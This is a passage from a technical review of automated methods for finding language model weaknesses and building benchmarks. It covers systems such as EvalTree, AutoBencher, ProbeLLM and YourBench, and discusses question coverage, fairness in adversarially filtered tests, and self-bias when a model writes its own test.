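The branch counts as weak if p is below 0.05. With a threshold of 40%, a branch of 20 questions is weak if the model answers three or fewer correctly (p = 0.016), since four correct answers give p = 0.051. A branch of 100 questions is weak with up to 31 correct answers. Every sub-branch with at least 20 questions must also have p below 0.05, so that the system doesn't report algebra as a weakness when only abstract algebra is.

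The system runs this test on every branch without correcting for the number of tests. If 100 separate branches all had a true accuracy of exactly 40%, up to five would look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when they choose the threshold.

#### How precise the descriptions are

Zeng and colleagues measured precision in two ways. The first uses questions they had kept out of the tree: 1,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 2,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o-mini picked out the questions that required each described skill, and the researchers calculated the target model's score on those questions. A lower score means the description identifies a real weakness more precisely.

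EvalTree compares its method with two others. TextDiff shows GPT-4o 50 of the tested model's failures and 50 of its successes and asks what that model is bad at. QualEval sorts the questions into a flat list of 20 skills. On both test sets, scores were lowest on the weaknesses that EvalTree found. WildChat has no answer key, so the score there was how often a judge preferred Llama 3.2 3B's response to Gemma 2 2B's.

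The individual results are more mixed. Llama 3.1 8B got 48.7% of the held-out MATH problems right. EvalTree listed recursive relationships and sequences as a weakness, and the model got 25.0% of those problems right. EvalTree also listed numeral systems, where the model scored 46.5%, only slightly below its overall score. The other methods made worse mistakes, listing areas where the model scored above its overall score. TextDiff's list included matrices and determinants (60.0%), and QualEval's included "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies" (48.9%).

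For the second measurement, the researchers invented a model whose weaknesses they knew. They wrote ten weaknesses for MATH and generated right and wrong answers with

probability of a correct answer = 0.7 × dᵐ

where m is the number of planted weaknesses that a question involves. With d = 0.2, the invented model gets 70% of ordinary questions right, but only 14% of those that involve one weakness. Precision is the share of a described weakness's questions that involve any planted weakness, averaged over the descriptions. Recall is the share of a planted weakness's questions that the descriptions cover, averaged over the planted weaknesses. With ten descriptions from each method, the results were

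| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 |

QualEval covers everything because its descriptions are broad. One planted weakness was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. EvalTree's description named the formulas, while those from the other two methods mentioned only polynomials and their roots. EvalTree also scored highest on WildChat for most list lengths, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

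However, the planted weaknesses were all skills, which suits a method that sorts questions by skill. EvalTree never reads the target model's wrong answers, so it couldn't discover that the model converts cups into teaspoons incorrectly. At most, it would report that the model is weak at some kind of ratio problem.

A weak branch can also reveal a flaw in how responses were judged. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, EvalTree found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models at sensitive and ethical communication. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and GPT-4 lost votes because it refused them. When only one of the two responses was toxic, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time.

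### Whether weak branches stay weak

In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested EvalTree on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 3,000 questions from each of four test sets, looked for weaknesses in one half and checked them on the other. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the models scored 4 to 22 points below their average on the weak branches. On DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, they scored at most 3 points below their average on the weak branches, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly above its average. EvalTree's success on MATH doesn't extend to every test set.

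They also report that EvalTree's ranking of weaknesses often did not hold in the second half, with a rank correlation of only 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro. This criticism is less fair, because they treated the order in which EvalTree lists its weak branches as a ranking by severity, when it is just the order in which EvalTree reaches them in the tree.

Their own method uses the models' results to shape the tree. At each branch, a language model reads the questions and proposes several ways to divide them. The system then favours the division that makes each model's results most uniform within the groups and the differences between models largest. With this rule, the models scored 13.6 points below their average on the weak branches, compared with 1.5 points below when the system chose among the same proposals at random.

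Scores on small branches can still mislead. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are nearly tied on MMLU-Pro, but GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% on anatomy and Claude scored 81.0%. These percentages fit 13 and 17 correct answers out of 21. A difference of four questions could easily be due to chance, especially when it is the largest difference in the comparison.

### Estimating skills without testing them

EvalTree can describe only the skills that its test set covers. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) presents ACE, a system meant to map a whole subject while testing only part of it. In ACE, o4-mini divides mathematics into 10 areas and 78 skills, such as Bayesian inference, and writes about 109 problems for each skill. An embedding model places the skills on a two-dimensional map, where skills with similar descriptions are close together.

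ACE then tests a few skills and estimates the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats scores at nearby points as related. In a common version, the correlation between two skills' scores is

correlation = exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²)

The length ℓ determines how quickly the relationship between two skills fades with distance. If the score on one skill is known exactly, the share of the variance that remains for another is 1 − correlation². This is 22% at a distance of ℓ/2, 63% at ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ, where the known score is almost no help. The version of ACE that worked best next tests the skill that would most reduce the total uncertainty over the map.

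Afkanpour and colleagues tried this on o3-mini, for which they already had scores on all 78 skills. ACE chose skills to test from one half and predicted the scores in the other half, and its prediction error fell as it tested more skills. Two rules for choosing the next skill had similar prediction errors, but one reduced the estimated uncertainty faster. This is weak evidence for that rule, because the estimated uncertainty depends mainly on where the tested skills lie on the map, not on whether the predictions were right.

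ACE assumes that similar skills have similar scores. If a model does badly at one skill but well at similar ones, ACE will predict a good score for that skill unless that skill is tested. An examiner looking for gaps wants to find these cases, so ACE is better for choosing which skills to test than for ruling out a weakness.

Many problems for the same skill were alike, so a skill's score may depend on only a few kinds of problem. Faulty problems were a smaller concern. The researchers checked 180 problems by hand and found 8 with wrong solutions. The automatic check caught 7 of those 8 but also rejected 14 good problems.

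### Testing a description on new questions

If a description of a weakness is accurate, the target model should fail more often on new questions that fit the description than on similar questions that don't. To test this, a fresh examiner sees only the description, not the original failures, and writes pairs of questions. One question in each pair has the feature thought to cause trouble, and the other is a control with the same topic, length and difficulty but without the feature. For the sugar problem, a pair might use ratios of 15 to 1 and 15 to 2.

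The controls are necessary because an examiner may simply write hard questions. Suppose the target model fails 22 of 40 questions that fit the description. If it also fails 21 of the controls, those failures give the description little support. If it fails only 8 controls, the description has identified a weakness. In that case, the model might fail both questions in 5 pairs, only the one that fits the description in 17, and only the control in 3. If the feature made no difference, the 20 pairs with one failure would split about evenly, and a split of at least 17 to 3 in that direction would happen about 0.1% of the time.

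A stronger model should answer the same pairs. If it also fails the first question more often, the feature may just make questions harder for every model. Both answer keys need the same checks, since a feature that causes errors in the target model may also cause them in the examiner.

None of the grouping studies has run this whole test. Huang and colleagues had people rate their descriptions but didn't write new questions from them. Zeng and colleagues checked theirs on held-out questions from the same test sets, without matched controls, as did Chen, Li and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues also generated new questions from their descriptions, but used those questions to train the model. The instructions in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution* require a description that a generator could use to produce more failures without seeing the original example.

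In the LivingArena tournament, target models failed more often in areas where they had failed before, even when a different examiner wrote the questions. This is evidence that the models are weak in those areas, but an area is much broader than a described mistake. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by which models pass or fail them and tests whether the groups predict the failures of a model that wasn't used to form them.

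*TRUE* (2026) comes closest to using matched controls. It adds a suspected cause of failure to problems that the model solved and removes it from problems that the model failed, recalculating the correct answer where necessary. If the description is right, the model should now fail problems in the first group and fail fewer in the second. These are altered versions of old problems, so they don't show whether the weakness extends beyond them. Writing 40 new pairs instead would cost less than $8 at ProbeLLM's cost per question.

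## Coverage compared with human-written test sets

Matched pairs of questions can confirm a weakness that an examiner has already described, but they can't reveal those it missed. To see what examiners miss and what they add, researchers compare their questions with human-written test sets such as MMLU. The result depends on how the researchers define coverage. Five hundred questions about a single economic theory may expose mistakes that no older test did and still leave out nearly all of economics.

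### What coverage can mean

| Meaning | How to measure it | What can inflate the result |
|---|---|---|
| Range of topics | Count the subjects that the questions cover | Asking only a few questions on each subject |
| Mix of recall and reasoning | Sort the questions by what they require | Counting a "why" question as reasoning when a model can repeat an explanation it has read |
| Known failure modes found again | List a model's known weaknesses and count how many the search finds | Descriptions so broad that they fit almost any failure |
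| New failure modes | Count the weaknesses that only the examiner finds | Splitting one mistake into several groups |
| New patterns in model rankings | Compare the ranking with one predicted from older tests | Noise and faulty answer keys |
| Likeness to real use | Compare the questions with those that users ask | Sampling an unusual group of users |

No study measures all six.

The range of topics is the easiest part of coverage to extend. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions in 1,000 domains, while MMLU has 57 subjects. But with ten questions per domain, the standard error of a model's accuracy in any one domain can be as high as 16 percentage points. MMLU has about 250 questions per subject, which lowers that maximum to about 3 points. By contrast, each AutoBencher run produces a large set of questions on one topic.

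Bai and colleagues point out that a single examiner may not have enough knowledge of a domain to write detailed questions about it, so they had four more models write questions alongside GPT-4. They report that the questions became more diverse. Adding examiners improves coverage only to the extent that the examiners have different gaps in their knowledge.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes its range of topics from human-written tests. Its system condenses an existing test set into a "domain card", which lists the test set's topics, typical terms and requirements. A model then writes new questions to fill quotas for topic, format and difficulty. After each batch, the system identifies what is still missing and prompts the model for more questions. The quotas stop the model from concentrating on the subjects it tends to write about most, but if the existing test omits a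 topic, the new one will probably omit it too.

### Recall, explanation and analysis

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the questions it had written, and those in four older collections, by what each question requires. Its labels matched human labels for 85 of 100 questions.

| Collection | Where the questions come from | Recall | Explanation | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Searches on Bing | 95% | 4% | 1% |
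| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowd workers reading Wikipedia | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| Natural Questions | Searches on Google | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| ELI5 | A Reddit forum for simple explanations | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4's questions | Written from memory | 22% | 43% | 35% |

GPT-4's questions are clearly the most balanced across levels, but its prompt asked for varied levels, so this mainly shows that it can follow such an instruction. The older collections were also easy to beat on balance because none of them was designed to test reasoning, unlike, say, collections of mathematics problems.

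A balanced mix of questions isn't realistic either. People who use a search engine mostly want a fact, and the two collections of real searches reflect that. Devoting a third of the questions to analysis gives more information about the weaker model's analysis, but the overall error rate won't match what those people would experience.

### Measuring new patterns in rankings

AutoBencher's novelty score measures whether a new test ranks models in an unexpected order. The system first predicts each model's accuracy on the new test from its accuracies a₁ to a_N on N older tests:

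predicted accuracy = b + θ₁a₁ + … + θ_N a_N

It chooses the weights θ and the constant b to fit the real accuracies as closely as possible. Then

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and real accuracies

Suppose the predicted order of five models is A, B, C, D, E, and the real order is A, B, E, D, C. C and E are each off by two places, so the squared differences add up to 8. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 8 / (5 × 24) = 0.6, so the novelty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A test that ranks the models exactly as predicted has a novelty of 0.

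Li and colleagues compared AutoBencher's questions with MMLU in history, economics and science. They used XOR QA, which covers seven languages, for the comparison in other languages, and a set that people produced with question-generating programs for mathematics. Each cell below lists the older tests first and AutoBencher second.

| Subject | Novelty | Separability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
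| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.031 → 0.042 | 0.103 → 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.011 → 0.026 | 0.056 → 0.321 |
| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.020 → 0.031 | 0.400 → 0.475 |
| Other languages | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.043 → 0.047 | 0.606 → 0.113 |
| Mathematics | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.178 → 0.122 | 0.386 → 0.514 |

Two of the 15 comparisons contradict the AutoBencher paper's claim that its questions improve on human-written test sets in all domains. Its questions in other languages were much easier than the older ones, and its mathematics questions separated the models less. The average gains the paper highlights (27 points in novelty, 22 in difficulty and 1 in separability) match the averages for history, economics and science alone. Over all five subjects, difficulty rises by only about 6 points, and separability falls slightly.

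The separability gains are doubtful even in the three subjects where the table shows them. Li and colleagues list the accuracies of all 17 models in an appendix, and by those figures MMLU separates the models more than AutoBencher does. MMLU's separability is about 0.15 in history, 0.15 in economics and 0.13 in science, compared with 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09 for AutoBencher. The table's scores may come from a smaller group of models.

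AutoBencher's questions are harder in these subjects, but the comparison exaggerates the difference in two ways. First, AutoBencher searches for a hard topic, while MMLU's score covers whole subjects. Second, AutoBencher's questions have no options to choose from, while MMLU's have four. The best model answered 53% of AutoBencher's history questions correctly. If it had guessed the rest from four options, it would have scored about 65%.

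High novelty is harder to interpret, because noise and faulty answer keys also produce unexpected rankings. Noise isn't the main cause here, since the models' accuracies correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 between three sets of questions that the examiner wrote on the same topic with different random seeds. But quirks in how GPT-4 Turbo writes questions would recur in all three sets, so the correlations don't rule them out. The mathematics set has by far the highest novelty, and one of its questions asks for the chance of drawing an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and then an even one from 2, 4, 6 and 8. If a model fails to answer 1, the strange wording may be the reason.

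### Fordism and the Permian extinction

Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth of the 17 models on MMLU's economics questions but 15th on AutoBencher's questions about Fordism, below several models with 7 billion parameters. OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, rose from eighth to first. AutoBencher's questions about the Permian extinction and secret societies produced similar surprises in the rankings.

To test whether the topics themselves caused these upsets, Li and colleagues had crowd workers use Wikipedia to write roughly 50 challenging questions on each topic. The ranks in their appendix show which upsets happened again on these questions.

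| Topic | Model | Rank on older tests | Rank on examiner's questions | Rank on crowd workers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordism | Gemini Pro | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Fordism | OpenChat 3.5 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Permian extinction | Gemini Pro | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| Permian extinction | Claude 2.0 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Secret societies | Gemini Pro | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Secret societies | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 3 | 7 |

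When people wrote the questions, only Gemini Pro's drop on Fordism clearly recurred, which is fairly good evidence that the model knew little about Fordism. It did slightly better than usual on the human-written questions about the Permian extinction, so its earlier drop there probably had more to do with GPT-4 Turbo's questions than with the subject.

Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. On the examiner's Fordism questions, 13 of the 17 models scored between 55% and 67%, so a few points could move a model many places. OpenChat tied with Claude 3 Sonnet for first place at 67%.

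Li and colleagues conclude that the novel failures don't depend on who writes the questions, and they report a novelty of 0.39 for both the examiner's and the crowd workers' science questions. Their published ranks don't support this. Calculated from those ranks, the novelty is 0.16 for the examiner's science questions and only 0.01 for the crowd workers', on which the models ranked almost exactly as predicted from the older tests. For economics, the same calculation gives 0.48 for the examiner and 0.36 for the crowd workers, close to the published 0.43 and 0.34.

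The crowd workers' questions cover the same topics as the examiner's, so we can also compare their difficulty directly. The best model got 13% of the crowd workers' economics questions wrong, compared with 32% of the examiner's. In history the figures were 27% and 44%, and in science 27% and 48%. The examiner's questions were harder in all three subjects, but in economics and science the models' scores differed less on them. Some of the extra difficulty may therefore come from flaws in the questions rather than gaps in the models' knowledge. For example, the question about a carbon ratio "below normal" makes little sense without its source.

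### Counting new failure modes

A ranking can change without showing what any model gets wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore clustered the mistakes that four models made on the five fixed test sets and compared those clusters with clusters of the mistakes that ProbeLLM found.

| Target model | Clusters from fixed tests | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
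| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

For Llama, 241 failures from the fixed tests fall into 4 clusters, while 239 from ProbeLLM fall into 19. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM finds more diverse and more specific weaknesses.

The fixed tests may have more variety than these counts suggest. The clustering depends partly on the text of each question, and a short Python problem looks more like other Python problems than like a HellaSwag story opening, whatever mistake the model makes. Failures from the five test sets could easily fall into about five clusters, one for each set, and the counts range from two to six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 228 clustered failures form only two groups, and it's hard to believe that the model made just two kinds of mistake.

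ProbeLLM starts from the same five test sets, so its clusters may partly reflect them too. But one examiner writes all the new questions, often on new topics, which should weaken the test sets' influence. Its variations of failed questions may also form small, dense clusters. Anyone with the data could check this by counting how many test sets appear in each cluster, or by clustering the error descriptions without the questions.

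The overlap test has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues clustered equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the fixed tests together, and counted a cluster as shared if it contained failures from both. Most clusters contained failures from only one source. They conclude that ProbeLLM finds most of the weaknesses that the fixed tests expose and many new ones. But the fixed tests produced only two to six clusters, so "most" may mean three or four. And if the examiner's questions differ in style from those in the fixed tests, the same mistake could be split into two clusters, making a known weakness look new.

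A useful control would be to have the examiner rewrite the old questions in its own style, keep the ones the model still fails, and see whether more clusters merge. Another would be to randomly split the failures from the fixed tests in half and run the overlap test on the two halves. Any cluster that appears in only one half can't be a new discovery.

Neither comparison estimates how many weaknesses both methods miss. Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals, and their simplest method would work here. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ failure modes, with m in common, then

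estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one search finds 20 failure modes, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 30. The two searches found 25 different failure modes, so about five remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because some weaknesses are easy for any search to find and others are hard for all of them. AutoDetect's repeated runs, which found different problems each time, would be a natural test of this method.

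### Reproducing a human-written test

Sometimes the aim is only to match an existing test cheaply. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns any collection of documents into a test. It splits the documents into passages and gives a model each passage along with a summary of the whole document. The model writes questions and answers and must support them with quotations from the passage. The system discards questions whose quotations don't closely match the text and merges near-duplicates.

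Shashidhar and colleagues used YourBench to imitate seven MMLU subjects, including astronomy and virology, from a few Wikipedia pages each, for less than $15 in total. Eight models then took the original and imitation tests. The averages below are calculated from the models' scores in each subject, because the paper's printed averages don't always match those scores.

| Model | MMLU | Generated questions |
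|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order. That is impressive for $15 but involved some luck, because three of the models are within 0.6 points of one another on the generated questions and each average has a standard error of about one point. The generated test barely separates Llama 3 70B from Qwen2.5 7B, although Llama 3 70B is almost 6 points ahead on MMLU. The models also differ widely in size and age, so most sensible tests would put Llama 2 7B last and Qwen2.5 72B near the top.

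The results for individual subjects agree much less. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the scores on the two tests have a correlation of only 0.38. The main reason seems to be that different subjects are hard on each test. For Qwen2.5 72B, virology is the weakest subject on MMLU, at 56%, and social science is among the strongest, at 91%. On the generated questions, the model scores 65% in virology and only 52% in social science, its weakest subject on that test. At least one of the tests is therefore misleading about where this model's gaps are.

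The generated social science questions look suspicious. Seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on them, although these models range from 7 to 72 billion parameters and scored 80% to 92% on the MMLU version. Wrong answer keys, or questions that nobody could answer without the article, would produce this pattern. In virology and anatomy, the generated questions were easier than MMLU's for seven of the eight models, although Shashidhar and colleagues describe the generated questions as consistently harder.

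A test that ranks models exactly as MMLU does has almost no novelty in AutoBencher's sense. That is desirable in a replacement for a leaked test, but such a test is of little use for finding out what MMLU missed.

### Diverse questions and sound ones

Shashidhar and colleagues also compared 26 models as question writers, using documents published after 1 March 2025. They measured diversity by turning each question into an embedding and combining two numbers. One is the average distance between questions. The other is the entropy of their distribution over clusters,

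entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

where p₁ to p_K are the shares of the questions in each of the K clusters. If 100 questions are spread evenly over four clusters, the entropy is 2. If 85 of them are in one cluster and five in each of the others, it is about 0.85.

People then judged 2,000 of the questions for clarity and for whether the document answered them. On average, about 85% were valid. Validity can conflict with diversity, because a model that sticks to simple facts rarely writes a bad question but leaves much of the document untested. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, 96%, and the lowest diversity score, 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest diversity score, 0.93, with 81% valid. DeepSeek-V3 offered the best compromise, with a diversity score of 0.90 and 90% valid.

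The diversity scores compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether questions scoring 0.93 are more or less varied than those a person would write. Scoring questions that people wrote from the same documents would provide a valuable reference point.

Zheng and colleagues measured how well questions distinguish strong models from weak ones. Six models wrote about 16,700 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, with two more models contributing to the English computer science set. At least ten models answered each set. A question's discrimination is the correlation between answering it correctly and doing well on the rest of the test. Among the six models that wrote questions for every set, GPT-5 mini's questions had the highest average discrimination, 0.30, while the other five models' averages ranged from 0.19 to 0.24.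 GPT-5 mini also had the lowest share of questions rejected as faulty or unusable, at 3.5%. Qwen3-Next, whose questions discriminated least, had 14.1% rejected.

From these results, Zheng and colleagues conclude that faulty questions go together with poor discrimination (a correlation of −0.62). That is plausible, but the correlation comes from six models and weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. They also report a rank correlation of 0.37 between a model's ability to answer questions and its ability to design tests. If this too comes from six models, chance alone would produce a value at least that high about a quarter of the time. *MathDuels* provides better evidence that strong solvers tend to write harder questions, with a correlation of about 0.60 in a contest between 19 entrants.

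The generated tests preserved the expected ranking of models much better in some subjects and languages than in others. The match between YourBench and MMLU may therefore not extend to other subjects.

Questions can also be difficult because they are flawed. When Zheng and colleagues asked for questions designed to trick models, Qwen3-Next's Chinese questions about people's beliefs lowered strong models' accuracy by 62 points compared with its ordinary ones. They attribute the drop to effective question design. But Qwen3-Next also had the highest share of rejected questions overall, so someone should read a sample of these before accepting that explanation.

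### What people reach and examiners miss

Human authors have the clearest advantage in languages other than English. The best model got 61% of the XOR QA questions wrong but only 11% of AutoBencher's translated ones. Native speakers wrote the XOR QA questions in their own languages, and what a Bengali or Finnish speaker wants to know may not appear in a popular English article. A model that writes questions from such articles will rarely cover it. The gap is large enough to take seriously, though faulty answer keys in XOR QA may account for part of it.

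People also have knowledge that no document contains. A nurse knows which instructions patients misunderstand, and an engineer knows which repairs fail after a year. An examiner that writes questions from Wikipedia has no access to this knowledge. Even in programming, where models can write and check new problems, the experts in the *AutoCode* study found that the models' problems mostly combined familiar techniques in new ways.

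Examiner models also find gaps that people miss, mainly because generating questions takes so little work. Nobody had written a test to find out whether Gemini Pro understood Fordism, and few people would write 50 questions on each of 40 topics to discover that such a test was needed. An examiner can also write questions about a report on the day it comes out. And it can base new questions on one model's earlier mistakes, which would make little sense for a test that hundreds of models will take.

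### Questions from real users

Test questions may not match what users ask, whether a model or a person writes them. Li and colleagues came closest to checking this when they had crowd workers rate the importance of economics questions. AutoBencher's questions scored slightly higher on average than MMLU's, and 41% of them were of high or critical importance, compared with 29% for MMLU. But 10% had no importance, compared with 2% for MMLU. The ratings also reflect how important a question seems rather than how often people ask it.

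BenchBuilder, a system from 2024, gets closer to real use by having a language model select demanding questions from people's conversations with chatbots instead of writing new ones. Most requests are easy, so the selected questions are still harder than typical use. The conversations also come from a site for comparing chatbots, whose visitors may not resemble the customers of a bank or a hospital.

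Real requests rarely come with correct answers. Many are for advice or a piece of writing, so the responses have to be compared by a judge, whose preferences affect the result. An examiner with search and code could instead take the factual requests from a company's records, work out the correct answer to each, and write variations of those the target model fails. The original requests would give an error rate for ordinary use, and the variations would help explain the failures.

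## Examiner bias and unfair rankings

Ranking models by their scores on the hard questions an examiner finds in a search is unfair to the model it searched. The examiner collected those questions because that model failed them, so it can't do well on the test.

Suppose models A and B each get 20% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, A fails 200, and B answers 80% of those correctly. If the test keeps only those 200, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although they are equally good. Keeping only the questions B fails would reverse the result.

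If a test contains only questions that A failed, A scores 0% even if it fails just 1% of all questions, so its score doesn't measure its ability. Errors that B shares with A narrow the gap between their scores, but B still scores 50% if it fails half of these questions. On a second attempt, A will usually score a little above 0%, because some of its original errors were bad luck.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) accepted short-answer questions only if several models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all answered them incorrectly. Those models' low scores are therefore partly due to the entry rule. Such a rule also lets in faulty questions, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong answer keys for 16 of 99 physics questions from the collection.

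A rule that treats both models alike, such as keeping every question that A or B fails, is fair to both. The test then has 360 questions, and each model gets 160 right (44%). But a third model that also errs independently on 20% of questions would score 80%, so the test is fair only between A and B. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) used a rule of this kind, keeping a question if at least one model's score on it passed a cutoff. Raising the cutoff hardly changed the ranking.

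### Tests selected against one model

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect with 18 language models and four existing test sets. Each model served in turn as the adversary. The researchers used small classifiers to answer the questions from the adversary's internal representations, then removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

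The remaining questions were harder for almost every model. On MNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Filtering hurt the adversary's own results most. Apart from the weakest models, which had little room to fall, almost every model dropped several places in the ranking on the set filtered with its own representations, and none rose.

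The other models' rankings also changed with the adversary. Some of this change is noise. Guessing gets about 33% on MNLI, and models scored between 35% and 45% on its hardest versions, so a few answers could move a model several places. The filtered sets also had more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and never using the adversary's own score to measure difficulty.

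The problem also affects current models. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 guess the answers to 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, seeing only the four options. Haiku made eight guesses per question, with the options in random order. Ovcharov removed the questions it guessed correctly at least five times, then gave 12 other models the same task. Haiku scored highest of the 13 models on a sample of the removed questions (80.0%) and lowest on the remaining questions (20.4%), where GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

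The distortion was much smaller when the models could also see the questions. In that case, Haiku ranked fourth on the removed questions and fifth on the rest. An adaptive search lacks this protection because it selects questions using the same kind of answer that the ranking would count.

Questions that defeat one model are often harder for others too, which makes them useful for finding weaknesses. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) found that questions aimed at a strong model generally also caused errors in weaker ones. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test about time series, all five other models scored lower on questions that Qwen 2.5 Omni got wrong than on those it got right. But the drops ranged from 5 to 29 points, which changed the ranking. InternVL 2.5 came first of the five on the questions Qwen got right, with 72%, and last on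 those it got wrong, with 43%.

A test that compares two models on topics chosen because model A failed on them is unfair to A, even if the questions are new. It is better to run the same search against each model and have both answer all the questions from both searches.

### From a search's error rate to failures in use

The error rate from a search can also mislead people about a single model. Suppose 70% of the questions that a shop's customers ask are about orders, 25% about deliveries and 5% about tax, and that a model gets 1%, 4% and 40% of these wrong. Its failure rate in use is

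0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.7%

If a search finds that the model does badly on tax questions, it might use 80% of its questions on tax and split the rest evenly, giving an error rate of 32.5%. Weighting each kind of question by how often customers ask it brings the figure back to 3.7%. The shop can estimate these shares from its records, so it doesn't need the exact probability of each question, as Kim and colleagues' method does. But the 40% error rate on tax has to be measured on typical tax questions. If the examiner wrote harder and harder ones after each failure, the weighted figure will also be too high.

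Weighting also can't correct for failures that the search never found. Suppose another 2% of requests concern refunds in foreign currencies, and the model fails all of them. The true failure rate is then about 5.6%, but the estimate stays at 3.7%. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing ordinary questions with questions chosen to expose failures. If a tenth of the questions come from the ordinary distribution, every possible question has some chance of appearing, and no failure can get a weight above 10.

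*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that the correction can go badly wrong. It estimates how often models write faulty code by sampling under conditions that make faults more common, then weighting the results to correct for this. Some estimates were far too low where the sample had missed most of the ways the code failed. Others were far too high because one rare failure turned up and received an enormous weight.

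*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model often handles orders of magnitude more requests in use than in testing. Even if it answers all 1,000 randomly drawn test questions correctly, it could still fail on about 0.3% of requests, or 3,000 in a million.

### Questions that suit the examiner

The examiner's knowledge and habits also affect the result, even without an adaptive search. It can't ask about a subject that doesn't occur to it, and it may avoid what it can't do well. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found signs of avoidance in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, were much easier to translate when it also wrote English translations of them. An automatic error score for the translations fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while the scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 fell only slightly. Gemini's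 large drop may have another cause, because many of the texts it wrote without translations got stuck in repetition.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured how much a model gains on a test that it wrote. They first divide its accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models on the same test, which corrects for difficulty. Then

self-bias = relative accuracy on its own test − relative accuracy on a human-written test

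Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding across seven models. If the group averages 60% on both tests, a self-bias of 0.103 amounts to about six percentage points. The study also estimated three causes of the bias separately.

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | The model wrote new keys for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
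| Choice of questions | Another model, o3-mini, reworded and answered the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | The model reworded human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The causes overlap, so their separate effects add up to more than the total. Wrong answer keys matter most because a model that makes the same mistake in the key and in its answer gets a point for it. Taking the key from a document or a calculation should therefore remove much of the advantage. The choice of questions has a small effect, but the measurement covers only questions that a model wrote within a given task, so it can't detect a subject that every model leaves out.

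Other models from the examiner's family may get part of the same advantage if they share its mistakes. However, coming from the same company is a poor predictor of whether two models answer alike. In Ovcharov's guessing task, nine models from other companies agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

### Separating the questions from the marking

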